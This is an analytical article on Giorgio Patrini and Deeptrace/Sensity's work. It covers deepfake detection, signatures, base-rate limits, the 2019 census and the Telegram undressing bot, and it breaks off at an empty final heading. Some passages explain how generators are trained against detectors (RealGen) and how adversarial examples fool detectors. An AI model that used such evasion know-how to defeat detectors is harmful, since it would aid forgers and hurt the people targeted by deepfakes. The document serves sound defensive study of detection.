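# Giorgio Patrini on deepfake detection and synthetic media threat intelligence

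## 2018: Digital signatures or detectors

Giorgio Patrini is an Italian machine-learning researcher and a co-founder of Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that began working on deepfake detection in 2018 and renamed itself Sensity in 2020. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording of a person made or altered with machine learning. Patrini treated deepfakes as a computer security problem, in which defenders and forgers keep adapting to each other and neither side wins permanently. He came to think that defenders also have to track who makes the fakes and with which tools.

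Patrini's speaker biography for CogX, a technology festival, lists a master's degree in computer engineering from Milan Polytechnic, a doctorate in machine learning from the Australian National University, and a job in Sydney building systems that learn from data while keeping it private. He then moved to the University of Amsterdam to work on generative models, which produce new images, sound or text resembling the examples they learned from. In a pandemic-era interview, Kaptur's *10 questions to a founder*, he said the idea for the company dated from 2018, when tools for faking a face or a voice became easy for non-experts to use and malicious uses spread online.

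### How deepfakes are made

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "Deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with the faces of Hollywood actresses. The face swaps of that period relied on autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild the image from it. To swap two faces, a forger trains one shared encoder on pictures of both people, with a separate decoder for each. The code comes to hold what the faces have in common, such as pose, expression and lighting. If the forger encodes a picture of the first person and rebuilds it with the second person's decoder, the second person's face appears with the first person's expression. The rest of the frame stays the same. *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (2019) points out that the body and its movements usually still belong to the stand-in actor.

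*Fighting Deepfakes Gets Real* (Warner, 2019) credits generative adversarial networks (GANs) to Ian Goodfellow, who invented them in 2014 as a doctoral student in Montreal. A GAN consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random noise into images. The discriminator is a built-in detector that receives a mixture of real and generated images and classifies each as one or the other. Training corrects the discriminator's mistakes and uses its output to adjust the generator, so that each adjustment makes the next images a little more likely to pass as real.

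### Trust and cheap tools

Patrini set out his position on 17 March 2018, before Deeptrace existed, in an essay on his own website, *Commoditisation of AI, digital forgery and the end of trust*. The essay uses "we" throughout and gives Patrini's address for replies. It opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of five American missiles to be a computer fault. It then describes a scenario set around 2020, in which CNN receives an anonymous video of Kim Jong-un ordering a nuclear strike. Intelligence agencies cannot tell whether the video is real, and an American president has to decide whether to act on it.

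In his main argument, Patrini wrote that people trust a digital recording because of "the absence of a technology capable of turning its meaning upside down". Photoshop users and film studios had been faking pictures for decades, but he argued that machine learning differed in two ways. It needs far less skill and effort, since computing power, training data and code are cheap or free. It also makes fakes more realistic, because an algorithm learns what looks real by comparing its output with real footage.

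The rest of the essay relies mainly on the effort needed to check a video. A government would send the Kim video to experts and check it against other sources, but someone scrolling through Facebook won't. That reader can't fall back on a reputable newspaper either, as they could with a false written story, because an honest editor may be no better at recognising a fake video than anyone else. Patrini's point about effort holds, though he probably overstated the first step of his argument. People also trust a video because of who shows it and what else they know, which is why the government in his example has other sources to consult.

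Patrini expected harm well beyond the news. A blackmailer could use a fake sex video. A court might hear a suspect's voice on a recorded call and be unable to confirm that the call took place. An accused person might have to find an alibi for every new picture, while each picture cost nothing to make. He compared this to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a website with requests until it fails.

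Patrini took seriously the idea that viewers might simply become more suspicious of video, just as readers stopped assuming that a printed notice came from an authority once printing became cheap. He gave two reasons to doubt that this would be enough. First, people readily believe a fake that confirms what they already think. Second, a public that doubts everything will also doubt true reports of unlikely events, so a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as too absurd to be true. Teaching suspicion makes this second problem worse. It would help to have a way to show that a given recording is genuine or forged.

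### The banknote comparison

The essay used banknotes as an example. Issuers print features that hardly anyone else can reproduce, such as holograms, microprinting and colour-changing ink. People also test notes in circulation, for instance with an iodine pen, which marks ordinary printer paper but not genuine notes.

The counterpart of the hologram is a digital signature, a cryptographic code that shows which key signed a file and whether the file has changed since. In the scheme Patrini described, the camera's hardware holds a private key, which is a secret number. When the camera records, it computes a signature from this key and the file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the file.

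A digital signature comes close to proof, but only under strong assumptions. An adversary who gets hold of the camera may be able to tamper with the key. Whoever checks the signature must also trust the public-key infrastructure, meaning the authorities that certify which key belongs to which device. Harmless edits, such as cropping a picture or raising its brightness, invalidate the signature just as malicious ones do. Patrini called designing a signature that tolerates such edits an open problem. (C2PA, a later standard, signs a record of the edits instead.) He also mentioned a proposal to log the time and place of each recording in a public ledger, but was unsure whether it was practical.

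An unsigned video may be fake, or it may come from an old phone that doesn't sign its recordings. A missing signature can't distinguish the two unless practically every recording device in circulation signs its files. Signatures have another weakness, which Patrini did not mention. A signing camera pointed at a screen will put a valid signature on a recording of a fake.

The alternative to a digital signature is a detector, a program that estimates from the content itself whether a file is fake. Detectors rely on the hypothesis that forgery leaves traces that people miss but a machine can learn to recognize. Patrini later told Science Focus, in *Deepfakes*, that any algorithm for manipulating images leaves geometric patterns behind. Training a detector requires examples of fakes, and Patrini thought defenders and forgers were roughly evenly matched in this respect. Forgers mostly use software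 that anyone can download, so defenders can run every reasonable tool themselves and train on the output.

A detector has the advantage of working on any file, whatever device it came from, but it gives only a probability. As forgeries improve, it stops working unless someone retrains it. An attacker can speed this up with adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations computed to mislead a neural network. Patrini cited 2017 work in which Carlini and Wagner fooled several fake-image detectors that they knew in advance, and other work showing that such alterations carry over, to some extent, from one network to another.

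A digital signature can authenticate a recording only if the camera signed it. Detectors can estimate whether other files are fake, and for a long time nearly all files would be unsigned. That is a good reason to start with detectors, as Patrini recommended, though he called them only a first step.

### Does the antivirus comparison hold?

In 2018, Patrini argued that detectors are worth building even if forgers answer each one with a better forgery, because virtually every problem in computer security works this way. Engineers deploy a protocol, somebody breaks it, and they deploy a stronger one. Virus writers and antivirus firms have competed like this for decades, and people still protect their computers.

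The comparison with antivirus software became Deeptrace's pitch. Warner quotes the company on building "the antivirus for deepfakes", and Google News Initiative's *Deeptrace (Round 6)* describes its video scanning as "akin to antivirus software". The listing for a conference talk by Patrini (2019), *Deepfakes*, qualifies the comparison: "An anti-virus system for deep fakes, kind of." Patrini told Kaptur that no deepfake detector could be foolproof, just as no spam filter or anti-malware program is. He likened new forgery tools to "zero-day vulnerabilities", flaws that attackers can exploit before defenders know of them. He added that a handful of tools produced the vast majority of deepfakes online, so a detector could still do well in practice.

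The comparison between fake videos and viruses works as an answer to defeatism, because an imperfect defence that needs constant updating can be well worth having. But it is no guide to how well the defender will do, and the two differ in ways that mostly hurt the defender.

The first difference is training. *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* objects that a GAN's generator learns by evading a detector, so a forger can retrain it against each new detector, and the resulting race is worse than the one in ordinary network security. Malware writers also test their work against defences, however. In *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (2025) announced the seizure of four domains that offered criminals counter-antivirus tools and services for disguising malware. A GAN's generator automates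 this kind of testing, because a detector's score can serve directly as its training signal.

*RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) aimed to make an open image generator's pictures more realistic by training it for about 230 steps with a reward for images that two detectors rated as real. On a scale from 0 to 100, one detector's average "real" score rose from 41 to 71 and the other's from 21 to 38. Scores also rose on two judges that weren't used in training. GPT-5, instructed to look for visible flaws, went from 43 to 93, and Effort, a specialist detector, went from 15 to 32. The generator had therefore learned to partly evade detectors it wasn't trained against, though Effort still rated its images closer to fake than real. Nobody retrained the detectors in response, so the experiment doesn't show how well defenders could adapt.

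The generator in that experiment was a diffusion model, which learns to make a picture by removing noise step by step. Diffusion models have largely displaced GANs and, unlike GANs, are not ordinarily trained to fool another network. This weakens the 2019 objection if it means that every generator evades detection by design, but the objection still holds if it means that a forger can add a detector to the training, as Ye and colleagues did.

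Defenders can make this harder by keeping the detector on their own servers. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) credits the same practice with slowing malware writers down. The protection is incomplete because attackers can still learn a detector's weaknesses by observing its predictions. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists such attacks, and Deeptrace's cloud service returned confidence scores to its customers.

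A more basic difference is that malware has to do something, which gives a detector behaviour to watch. In March 2026, AV-Comparatives ran 20 consumer products against 10,000 malicious files. The products caught 96.8% on average by scanning the files with an internet connection. The testers then ran the files that the scans had missed, so that the products could watch for suspicious behaviour. The protection rate rose to 99.79%, which cut the share of samples that got through about fifteenfold. (The testers had removed some samples that every product detected, so scanning probably does better in everyday use.) A fake video does nothing when someone plays it, so its detector has only the equivalent of the first scan.

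There is also a limit in principle. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, proved it in a few lines. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of real images and $q(x)$ that of generated ones, and let $\pi_r$ and $\pi_f$ be the shares of real and fake images in the pool. For each image $x$, the best possible detector picks whichever class is more probable, so its accuracy is

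$$\text{Acc}^{*} = \int \max\{\pi_r\, p(x),\ \pi_f\, q(x)\}\,dx .$$

If the generator matches reality exactly, then $q = p$ and the integral reduces to $\max\{\pi_r, \pi_f\}$, which is 50% when there are equal numbers of real and fake images. As long as $q$ differs from $p$, some detector can do better than guessing.

How well a detector can do depends on how much generated images differ from real ones and on how many pixels the image has. *Limits of Deepfake Detection* (Agarwal and Varshney, 2019) derives bounds for images from GANs. In one version, an ideal detector's probability of error is at most $(1 - d^2)^{n/2}$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $d$ measures the distance between generated and real images, from 0 to 1. For an image of a million pixels and $d = 0.01$, the bound is around $10^{-22}$. At $d = 0.001$ it is 0.61, which guarantees nothing because a coin toss is wrong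 only half the time. Halving $d$ means the defender needs about four times as many pixels for the same guarantee. The particular numbers mean little because the bounds treat pixels as independent, and pixels in photographs are not. The general trend matters more: high resolution favours the defender, but a better generator can cancel the advantage.

None of this refutes Patrini, who never claimed that the contest would last forever. The essay grants that the long-run limits of generative models are hard to know and expects the race between attack and defence to hold "in the short-medium term". Touradj Ebrahimi, who heads a signal-processing laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL, was bleaker in EPFL's *Deepfake Arms Race*, saying that the game "is not winnable beyond the short term". The antivirus slogan omits this time limit. Detectors may eventually face fakes that are identical to real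 files, a problem antivirus firms do not have because a harmful program always differs from a harmless one.

### The weekend experiment

Patrini also wanted to know whether fakes could be detected when people could see nothing wrong with them. The essay describes a "weekend experiment" on 450 frontal photographs of about 27 people, from a 1999 Caltech collection. An open-source program swapped faces between pictures of the same person, which should have made the swaps especially convincing and especially hard to detect.

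The team divided the pictures by person, so that no one's face appeared in both training and testing. That gave 520 images for training, 126 for choosing the best model and 170 for the test, half real and half fake in each set. The detector was an ensemble of ten neural networks already trained to recognise everyday objects. It classified 144 of the 170 test images correctly (84.7%). The team then ran it on another 820 fakes to better estimate its recall, the share of fakes that a detector finds, which was also 84.7%.

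Ten volunteers judged 20 of the test pictures with no time limit. Half had some training in machine learning or computer vision. They knew they were looking for face swaps but had no instructions on how to spot them. They went through the pictures first at the reduced size used for the networks, then at full size.

| Average accuracy | 256 × 256 pixels | 896 × 592 pixels (full size) |
|---|---|---|
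| Ensemble of ten networks | 84.7% | not tested |
| Five volunteers trained in the field | 57.0% ± 4.0 | 87.0% ± 7.5 |
| Five volunteers without training | 48.0% ± 6.0 | 63.0% ± 17.5 |

On small images, the untrained volunteers were guessing and the trained ones did little better, so the networks had detected something that people could not see. At full size, the trained volunteers did as well as the networks.

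The essay tells readers to take the numbers "with a grain of salt" because there were few volunteers and few test pictures. The networks had also trained on hundreds of swaps while the volunteers had seen none, though the volunteers could learn as they went along and the networks judged each picture separately. The full-size round used the same 20 pictures as the first, so the effect of higher resolution can't be separated from that of practice. Patrini was also confident that adversarial examples would drastically weaken the detector unless it had a defence against them.

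A bigger limitation is that one program made all the fakes used in training and testing. Patrini had written that a defender may not know the forger's algorithm, but the experiment never tested the detector on an unfamiliar one. It shows that a known tool can leave traces that people can't see in small pictures, but not how well a detector would work on fakes from later tools.

Later work supports the finding about image size, at least for people. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found that human accuracy rises with resolution, while that of most automated detectors does not. Aczel and colleagues' detectors, however, improved as the resolution of generated medical images increased from 32 to 128 pixels a side. It is unknown whether Patrini's networks would have done better with full-size photographs.

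### What 84.7% means outside the test

Half the test images were fake, but very few images are fake in most places where someone might use a detector. The essay doesn't report a false-alarm rate (the share of genuine files that a detector wrongly labels fake), but its figures imply one. The calculation below is not Patrini's.

On a balanced test, accuracy is the average of two numbers: the recall, and the share of genuine images that the detector correctly passes. If the accuracy and the recall are both 84.7%, the share of genuine images passed must be 84.7% as well. The remaining 15.3% are false alarms. (This assumes that recall on the 170 test images was the same as on the 820 extra fakes.)

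If 100 of 10,000 images are fake, the detector catches about 85 of them. It also flags 15.3% of the 9,900 genuine images, or about 1,515. Roughly 5% of its 1,600 alarms are therefore correct.

A far better detector still struggles when fakes are this rare. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula. If $\pi$ is the share of fakes, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

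$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

If 1% of items are fake, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate is right in about 48% of its alarms. Real systems can do much worse. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculated that nearly nine in ten alerts from one set of combined detectors would be false with the same share of fakes. Patrini's implied false-alarm rate of 15.3% in 2018 still compares well with some recent results. The detectors in *LAION-Mobile* (2026) wrongly flagged at least 17% of real smartphone photographs when their thresholds were set using recent fakes.

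Computer security had this problem long before deepfakes. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even if a monitoring system caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed attacks do, and expected that staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. If deepfake detection is a security problem like any other, false alarms will limit deepfake detectors in the same way.

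The same detector's alarms are much more reliable when there is already a reason for suspicion. If half the clips that reach a newsroom's verification desk are fake, 84.7% of its alarms are correct. Media companies that wanted to vet footage from the public were among Deeptrace's early clients, and even a mediocre detector could be useful to them. But Patrini worried most about the person scrolling through Facebook, for whom nearly every alarm would be false because nearly everything in the feed is genuine.

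## 2018 to 2020: Counting deepfakes and watching their makers

A detector's usefulness depends on where people run it, and in 2018 hardly anyone knew where deepfakes were or how many existed. Deeptrace first counted deepfake videos in December 2018 and counted them again in June and July 2019. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reported the results that September. Patrini signed the foreword alone and wrote the rest with three colleagues, including Henry Ajder, Deeptrace's head of research.

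The second count found 14,678 videos, up 84% from 7,964 seven months earlier, which the report rounds up to "almost 100%". About 96% were pornographic. The team studied five large deepfake pornography sites in detail, and the videos on the four that displayed view counts had 134 million views in total.

Prices for a custom deepfake video started at $2.99. One service needed 250 photographs of the person and two days of processing. Individual sellers offered face swaps for $30 and cloned voices for $10 per 50 words. The team also found 20 forums where people helped each other make deepfakes. Thirteen of them disclosed their membership, which totaled 95,791 accounts, though some people probably belonged to several forums.

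### How the team counted

Most of the total, 13,254 videos, came from nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography, which the team found through Google searches such as "deepfake porn website" and through links on forums. Another 802 came from eight of the ten most popular general pornography sites. The team typed "deepfake" into each site's search box and recorded the number of results. One site had disabled the word, so they searched that site by hand. The remaining 622 videos were non-pornographic and came from YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion. A YouTube search for "deepfake" also returned videos that only discussed the subject, so on YouTube the team counted only videos from channels that specialised in making deepfakes.

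The two pornographic groups add up to 14,056 videos, or 96% of the total. That percentage covers only fakes that were openly labelled as such. A person who passes off a fake as real doesn't put "deepfake" in the title, and CNN's *The number of deepfake videos online is spiking. Most are porn* noted at the time that creators don't always mark their videos. Ajder also told IEEE Spectrum, in *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, that the team had largely skipped the dark web and hadn't searched much beyond the English-speaking internet.

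It's hard to tell which way this biases the 96%. Pornography sites advertise that their videos are deepfakes because the label attracts viewers, while political forgers hide it, which would make the figure too high. But a man who sends a fake sex video of his former partner to her friends also leaves nothing for a search engine to find, which would make it too low. The count is good evidence that thousands of pornographic deepfakes existed and that sites made money from them, but much weaker evidence of what share of all deepfakes they made up.

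The figures on victims come from a smaller sample. Patrini told Vice, in *Most deepfakes are porn harassment not fake news*, that the team checked the gender of the people in 7,144 videos from five pornography sites and in fewer than 500 from 14 YouTube channels. Everyone they identified in the pornographic videos was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. The 99% figure partly reflects how the team identified people. They looked up names from the video titles in Wikidata, a public database that mostly covers well-known people. Private people usually have no entry, so this method was unlikely to find many private victims.

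Siwei Lyu, who researches digital forensics, and Siddharth Garg of New York University told IEEE Spectrum that a university should lead the next count and submit it to peer review. Outsiders couldn't repeat Deeptrace's count because the team had withheld the names of the sites to avoid publicising them.

### What later counts added

Deeptrace kept counting deepfake videos after it became Sensity. It had found 49,081 by June 2020, according to Discover magazine, and 85,047 by that December, according to the survey *Deepfake* (2022). In 2023 another company, Security Hero, published its own count.

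| Date | Deepfake videos found | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 7,964 | Deeptrace |
| July 2019 | 14,678 | Deeptrace |
| June 2020 | 49,081 | Sensity |
| December 2020 | 85,047 | Sensity |
| 2023 | 95,820 | Security Hero |

The first two counts used roughly the same sources, according to Quartz's *Deepfake videos feature mostly porn according to new study from Deeptrace Labs*, so the 84% rise probably reflects real growth. The later rises are harder to interpret. Patrini said one aim of the company's research was to find new places where deepfakes spread, and each new source adds old videos to the total as well as new ones.

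Sensity's numbers had been doubling about every six months. At that pace the total would have passed two million by the middle of 2023, yet Security Hero found only 13% more videos than Sensity had in 2020. Growth may have slowed, but the two companies probably also counted differently. WIRED reported on a researcher who scraped 35 sites that host deepfake pornography. The two largest had 44,000 videos each, and five others had more than 10,000 each. Those seven sites alone held over 138,000, well above Security Hero's figure for the whole internet.

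People still cite the 96% figure, although the web it described has changed. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* traced it to a Northern Ireland Assembly debate in January 2026, where one member cited it and two others cited Security Hero's 98%. The fact-checkers judged both figures supported and noted that the two companies had used similar methods. Because both counts would miss the same unlabelled fakes, the second can only partly confirm the first.

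People have also misread the census. FactCheckNI quotes the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* as saying that 81% of the deepfake abuse on YouTube targeted female entertainers and 12% female politicians. In the census, those percentages cover entertainers and politicians of both sexes. The YouTube videos were not pornographic, some were harmless jokes, and 61% of the people in them were men.

A better way to find unlabelled fakes is to collect ordinary posts and run a detector on them. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), researchers did this with images posted on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week around the vote. However, the detector's mistakes end up in the count. If 1% of the images are fake, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 0.9% of the images correctly and 0.99% wrongly. The total, 1.89%, is nearly twice the true share. Researchers can correct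 for this if they know both error rates on the kind of image they collected. A sample of election posts can't replace a count of pornography sites, so the 96% figure still has no direct update.

### Gabon and Malaysia

The census describes two political crises in which Deeptrace had given technical advice. The first was in Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had been receiving medical treatment abroad since October 2018 and had not appeared in public. In December the vice president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke, and the government then released a video of his New Year's address. According to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), critics noticed that his face looked rigid and he blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against Bongo twice, called the video a deepfake. A week after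 its release, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video's oddness as proof that something was wrong with the president.

Deeptrace told Mother Jones that it didn't believe the video was a deepfake but couldn't be certain. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist then at Dartmouth, thought something looked wrong but couldn't be certain either. Ajder and colleagues write that later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and Bongo went on to appear in public. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who suspected the government of hiding Bongo's condition, had offered the simplest explanation, that the man in the video was Bongo and a stroke had changed his face and speech.

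The suspicion spread, but its role in the coup is uncertain. The Global Observatory's *Gabon Coup Attempt a Potential Early Warning Sign* (2019) reports that the coup's leader, Lieutenant Obiang, gave the address as his motive, and adds that Bongo "seemed to deliver [it] with difficulty". An officer could have concluded from a genuine video that the president was too ill to govern.

In June 2019, videos appeared online that seemed to show Azmin Ali, Malaysia's economic affairs minister, having sex with a rival minister's male aide. Sex between men is a crime in Malaysia. The aide said the footage was real, and police arrested him. Azmin and his supporters, including the prime minister, argued that it was a deepfake made to end Azmin's career. Kevin Nguyen, a forensics expert at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, checked three of the videos and found no manipulation, but Malay Mail (2019)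 reported that he couldn't rule out a deepfake.

The attorney general closed the case in January 2020. Malaysia's cybersecurity agency, American forensic experts and a private analyst had examined the videos and concluded that the footage was real but too poor to identify anyone, according to Reuters' *Malaysia’s attorney-general drops sex-video case; minister denounces plot*. Azmin said the decision vindicated him. The deepfake claim had confused the public debate for months, but it didn't decide the case. Even a perfect detector would not have helped the prosecutors, who needed to know who was in the video, because an unaltered recording can show a lookalike.

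In the foreword, which he also posted on his own site as *Mapping the deepfake landscape* (2019), Patrini called the two cases possibly the most powerful signs of "how deepfakes are already destabilizing political processes". Nobody had shown that either video was a deepfake. The co-written conclusion more carefully attributes the destabilization to awareness of deepfakes. In MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019), Ajder similarly said the more tangible threat was that people could invoke deepfakes "to make the real appear fake". Patrini had warned of this in 2018.

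MIT Technology Review reports that the census found no known case of a deepfake in a disinformation campaign. This is weak evidence that none existed, because the team mostly searched for videos labelled as deepfakes.

### Visual threat intelligence

Patrini saw the count as part of building a defence. "Doing modeling of your adversaries is, in a way, the first step," he told CNN. By 2020 Sensity was selling this research as a service called "visual threat intelligence". The company monitored who was making harmful images and videos, which tools they used and where the material spread, and warned the people targeted.

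Patrini told Kaptur that Sensity's researchers first studied who developed the tools, how these adversaries sold their services or made money from videos, and how the results spread. From this they learned where to look. He said their software then continuously searched hundreds of sources, including underground forums and the dark web, for compromising and possibly fake material that matched a customer's criteria, and automatically alerted the customer when it found any.

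The customer could then hand the matter to their own lawyers or pay Sensity to arrange a takedown through partner firms. If a site refused to cooperate, Sensity could try to have search engines stop listing it.

Customers who already had a suspicious file could use a separate detection service. They sent the file or a link to Sensity's servers, which automatically tested for traces of known generation tools and returned a report with confidence scores. A newsroom could make this part of its process for handling incoming footage. The monitoring was for people the detection service couldn't help, such as an actress who didn't know that a video of her existed.

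Monitoring also reduces false alarms, which overwhelm a detector on an ordinary social media feed. On a forum where people trade deepfakes, most of the videos are fake, so even a mediocre detector is usually right. On a site that hosts only deepfakes, the customer hardly needs a detector and mainly needs to recognise whose face is in the video.

The service also covered what Patrini called "other forms of malicious visual media", and an example in the census shows why this was useful. In May 2019 somebody slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words. It had 6.3 million views by the end of July. Because this took only basic editing, a detector trained on machine-learning fakes would not be expected to flag it, but a monitoring service could still have found it and warned her office.

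Monitoring can find only what people post somewhere it can reach. The census describes a fraud that a crawler could not have intercepted. In March 2019, a British energy firm wired $243,000 to a fraudster after its chief executive took a call from someone who sounded like his German boss. The insurer said the voice was synthetic, but nobody released a recording. Patrini told Kaptur that Sensity had recently found several tools for swapping faces live on Zoom and Skype, and that it would look into ways to detect them.

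### Can detectors keep up?

An early case illustrates Patrini's view that forgers and defenders would keep responding to each other. Lyu discovered that people in deepfakes didn't blink, because forgers trained their software on photographs, in which people usually have their eyes open. *Playing Offense And Defense With Deepfakes* (Price, 2019) dates Lyu's paper to June 2018. Within a week, deepfakes that blinked were appearing online, a researcher named Stamm recalled in ITPro's *Real-time deepfakes are becoming a serious threat*. Bongo's critics counted his blinks half a year later, when forgers had already learned to pass that test. He seems to have failed it because he was ill.

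The same episode comes up in *Sensity deepfake detection*, I amsterdam's interview with Patrini. The page is dated 2025, but it gives Sensity's count as 44,000 deepfakes, which puts the interview in about the first half of 2020. "As soon as a weakness is found, someone fixes it," Patrini said. "So, I don't think this is a problem that will ever be solved completely."

Patrini was hopeful about detectors because a handful of tools produced most deepfakes. He told Discover in the summer of 2020 that forgers chose these tools because they were easy to use and well maintained, and that perhaps 99% of the videos Sensity found were face swaps. IEEE Spectrum, citing the census, reported that most amateur deepfakes were made with code from eight public repositories, all descended from the original Reddit user's program. A company that watches the forums can see which tools are becoming popular and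 retrain its detector on their output.

A short formula, which is not Patrini's own, makes the argument easier to check. Let $s$ be the share of fakes that come from tools the detector has trained on. Its recall over all fakes is then

$$R_{\text{total}} = s\,r_{\text{known}} + (1-s)\,r_{\text{new}},$$

where $r_{\text{known}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are its recall on fakes from known and new tools. Suppose that it catches 95% of the first kind and 50% of the second. If known tools make 90% of all fakes, it catches 90.5% overall. If they make only half, it catches 72.5%. Every ten points of $s$ are worth 4.5 points of recall, so tracking tools pays off even if the detector never gets better at handling unfamiliar ones.

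The formula gives every fake equal weight, although some matter more than others. Someone who wants to forge a president's order to attack has a strong reason to avoid popular software, so a detector could catch 90.5% of all fakes and still miss the most important one. Patrini's argument works much better for the many low-effort, abusive fakes that the census found than for the Kim Jong-un video he had imagined in 2018.

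The handful of tools may also have grown. ASIS International's *Researchers* reported in May 2025 that the Oxford Internet Institute had found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people on a single platform. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since 2022. $s$ could still be high if most of these models are variants of a few image generators and leave similar traces, but if the traces differ, each variant is in effect a new tool.

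The argument's main weakness is that Sensity estimated which tools were popular from the fakes it found. Kaptur asked Patrini how he could know that the company had found every instance. He answered that the monitoring system's recall was hard to estimate because no benchmark existed and nobody had published a comparable study.

That gap could lead the company to greatly overestimate its detector. Suppose known tools make only half of all fakes, and the monitor finds 80% of those but 10% of the rest, because people with unusual tools post in places it doesn't watch. For every 1,000 fakes, it would find 400 from known tools and 50 from new ones. The company would conclude that known tools made 89% of fakes and expect its detector to catch about 90% of all fakes, when it would actually catch 72.5%.

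A second, independent monitor would give a rough check on the first. If it found 800 fakes and the first had already found 400 of them, the first monitor's recall would be about 50%. But the two would have to search in different ways, because two companies that both looked for the word "deepfake" would find many of the same videos and conclude that they were missing very little.

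## 2020 to 2022: Who should answer for misuse

Monitoring can find a fake, but someone else has to remove it or stop the next one. Patrini discussed who should be responsible only case by case, mostly in interviews about Sensity's investigations. Each time he gave much the same explanation, that the companies best placed to prevent misuse had little reason to do so.

### DeepNude and the Telegram bot

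DeepNude was an app that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli report in *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) that it launched on 23 June 2019, attracted over 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads, and went offline five days later. Its creators announced that nobody else would get access to the technology, according to MIT Technology Review's *A deepfake bot is being used to “undress” underage girls* (2020). Three weeks later they sold the licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000. Others reverse engineered the program and shared improved versions through code repositories and torrent sites.

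The 2019 census treated DeepNude as a tool whose makers had lost control of it. That is a fair description of the copies, but the creators chose to sell the licence. The sale may have made little difference, because a bot that did the same job had opened on the messaging app Telegram eight days earlier, on 11 July 2019. Ajder and colleagues thought the bot probably ran on an open-source version of DeepNude.

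Patrini told The Verge, in *Deepfake bots on Telegram* (2020), that image-processing code similar to the bot's was freely available online, but that using it took programming skill and powerful hardware. "The key difference is accessibility of this technology," he said. The bot's operators ran the software on their own servers, so a customer needed only a phone and one photo of the woman, while one face-swap service in the census had required hundreds.

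This difference affects who can usefully be held responsible. Pressure on developers works mainly before they release their code, because nobody can recall it once thousands of people have copied it. But a bot needs servers, a way to collect money and a platform that carries it, and the companies providing these can withdraw them. Patrini told Tech Brew, in *Pornographic “Deepfake Ecosystem” on Telegram Uncovered by Sensity*, that the operators could advertise and charge openly because such services weren't illegal, or were at most in a legal grey area.

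The operators made money partly by charging users to remove a safeguard, the watermark on free pictures. For about $1.50, a user could buy a batch of "premium coins" to get rid of it and skip the queue. DeepNude had also charged to remove its watermark. A toolmaker who sells unmarked copies can't be relied on to label fakes, however good the labeling technology is. Users could also earn tokens for the premium features by posting pictures that other members liked. "The creator will receive an incentive as if he's playing a game," Patrini told MIT Technology Review.

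### How many women?

The summary of the Telegram report gives the number of women targeted as about 104,852. According to the body of the report, this is a count of photos that the team found in two public channels at the end of July 2020 and used to estimate the number of women. The method counts a woman more than once if she appeared in several photos, but it also misses photos that users kept or shared privately. Ajder and colleagues believed the true number was probably much higher.

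Press accounts added to the confusion. MIT Technology Review wrote of "at least 100,000 women", but a count of photos can't establish a minimum number of people. Tech Brew reported that the bots had created 104,000 pictures, but that figure covered only those posted publicly. BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea* put the number of women at more than 680,000, a figure that isn't in the report.

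The report also states that 70% of the targets were private individuals. This figure comes from a poll in the bot's main channel, in which 70% of voters said they mostly wanted pictures of private individuals and 16% chose celebrities. Each voter counted once, whether they had uploaded photos of fifty classmates or tried the bot once on an actress, so the poll can't show what share of the targeted women were private individuals. But the team also looked at the pictures, and most of the originals seemed to come from social media pages or private messages, so the claim that most targets were private individuals is well supported, even though the exact percentage isn't.

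A limited number of the pictures appeared to show minors, according to the report Patrini co-wrote. He put it more strongly to MIT Technology Review, saying that the targets were "usually" young girls and that some were obviously underage.

These findings correct the impression left by the census, in which almost every identified victim of deepfake pornography was an entertainer. They also changed what Patrini said about politics. In October 2020, a year after warning that deepfakes were already destabilizing politics, he told The Verge that the political threat had been "miscalculated", because a propagandist could get a similar effect from Photoshop with less effort. He told BuzzFeed News that deepfakes would soon be "a problem for everybody" and were not primarily a problem for democracy.

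The revision was sensible given what Sensity had found, and it changed who needed to act. Newsrooms and intelligence agencies can check a suspicious political video, but they are not involved when a schoolboy uploads a photo of a classmate.

### "It's not their business"

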